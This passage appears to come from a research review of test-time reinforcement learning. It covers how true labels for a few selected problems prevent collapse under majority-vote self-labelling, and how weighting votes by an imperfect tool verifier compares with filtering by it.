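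*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses true answers for a few selected problems and majority labels for the rest. According to Gupta and Joshi, true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the method selected the problems, but not when they were chosen at random. A true label makes a difference only where the majority is wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that in one study the majority was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 problems. At that rate, labeling a random 20% of the problems would correct about 20% of the errors, while labeling only problems the majority got wrong would correct 77%.

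An unreliable outside check can still help if it only changes how much each response counts in the vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses external tools to verify responses before the vote. Gupta and Joshi report that only 25% to 39% of the responses its verifier approved were correct. Giving approved responses extra weight still beat plain majority voting on all 15 combinations of model and test, but discarding unapproved responses made results worse.
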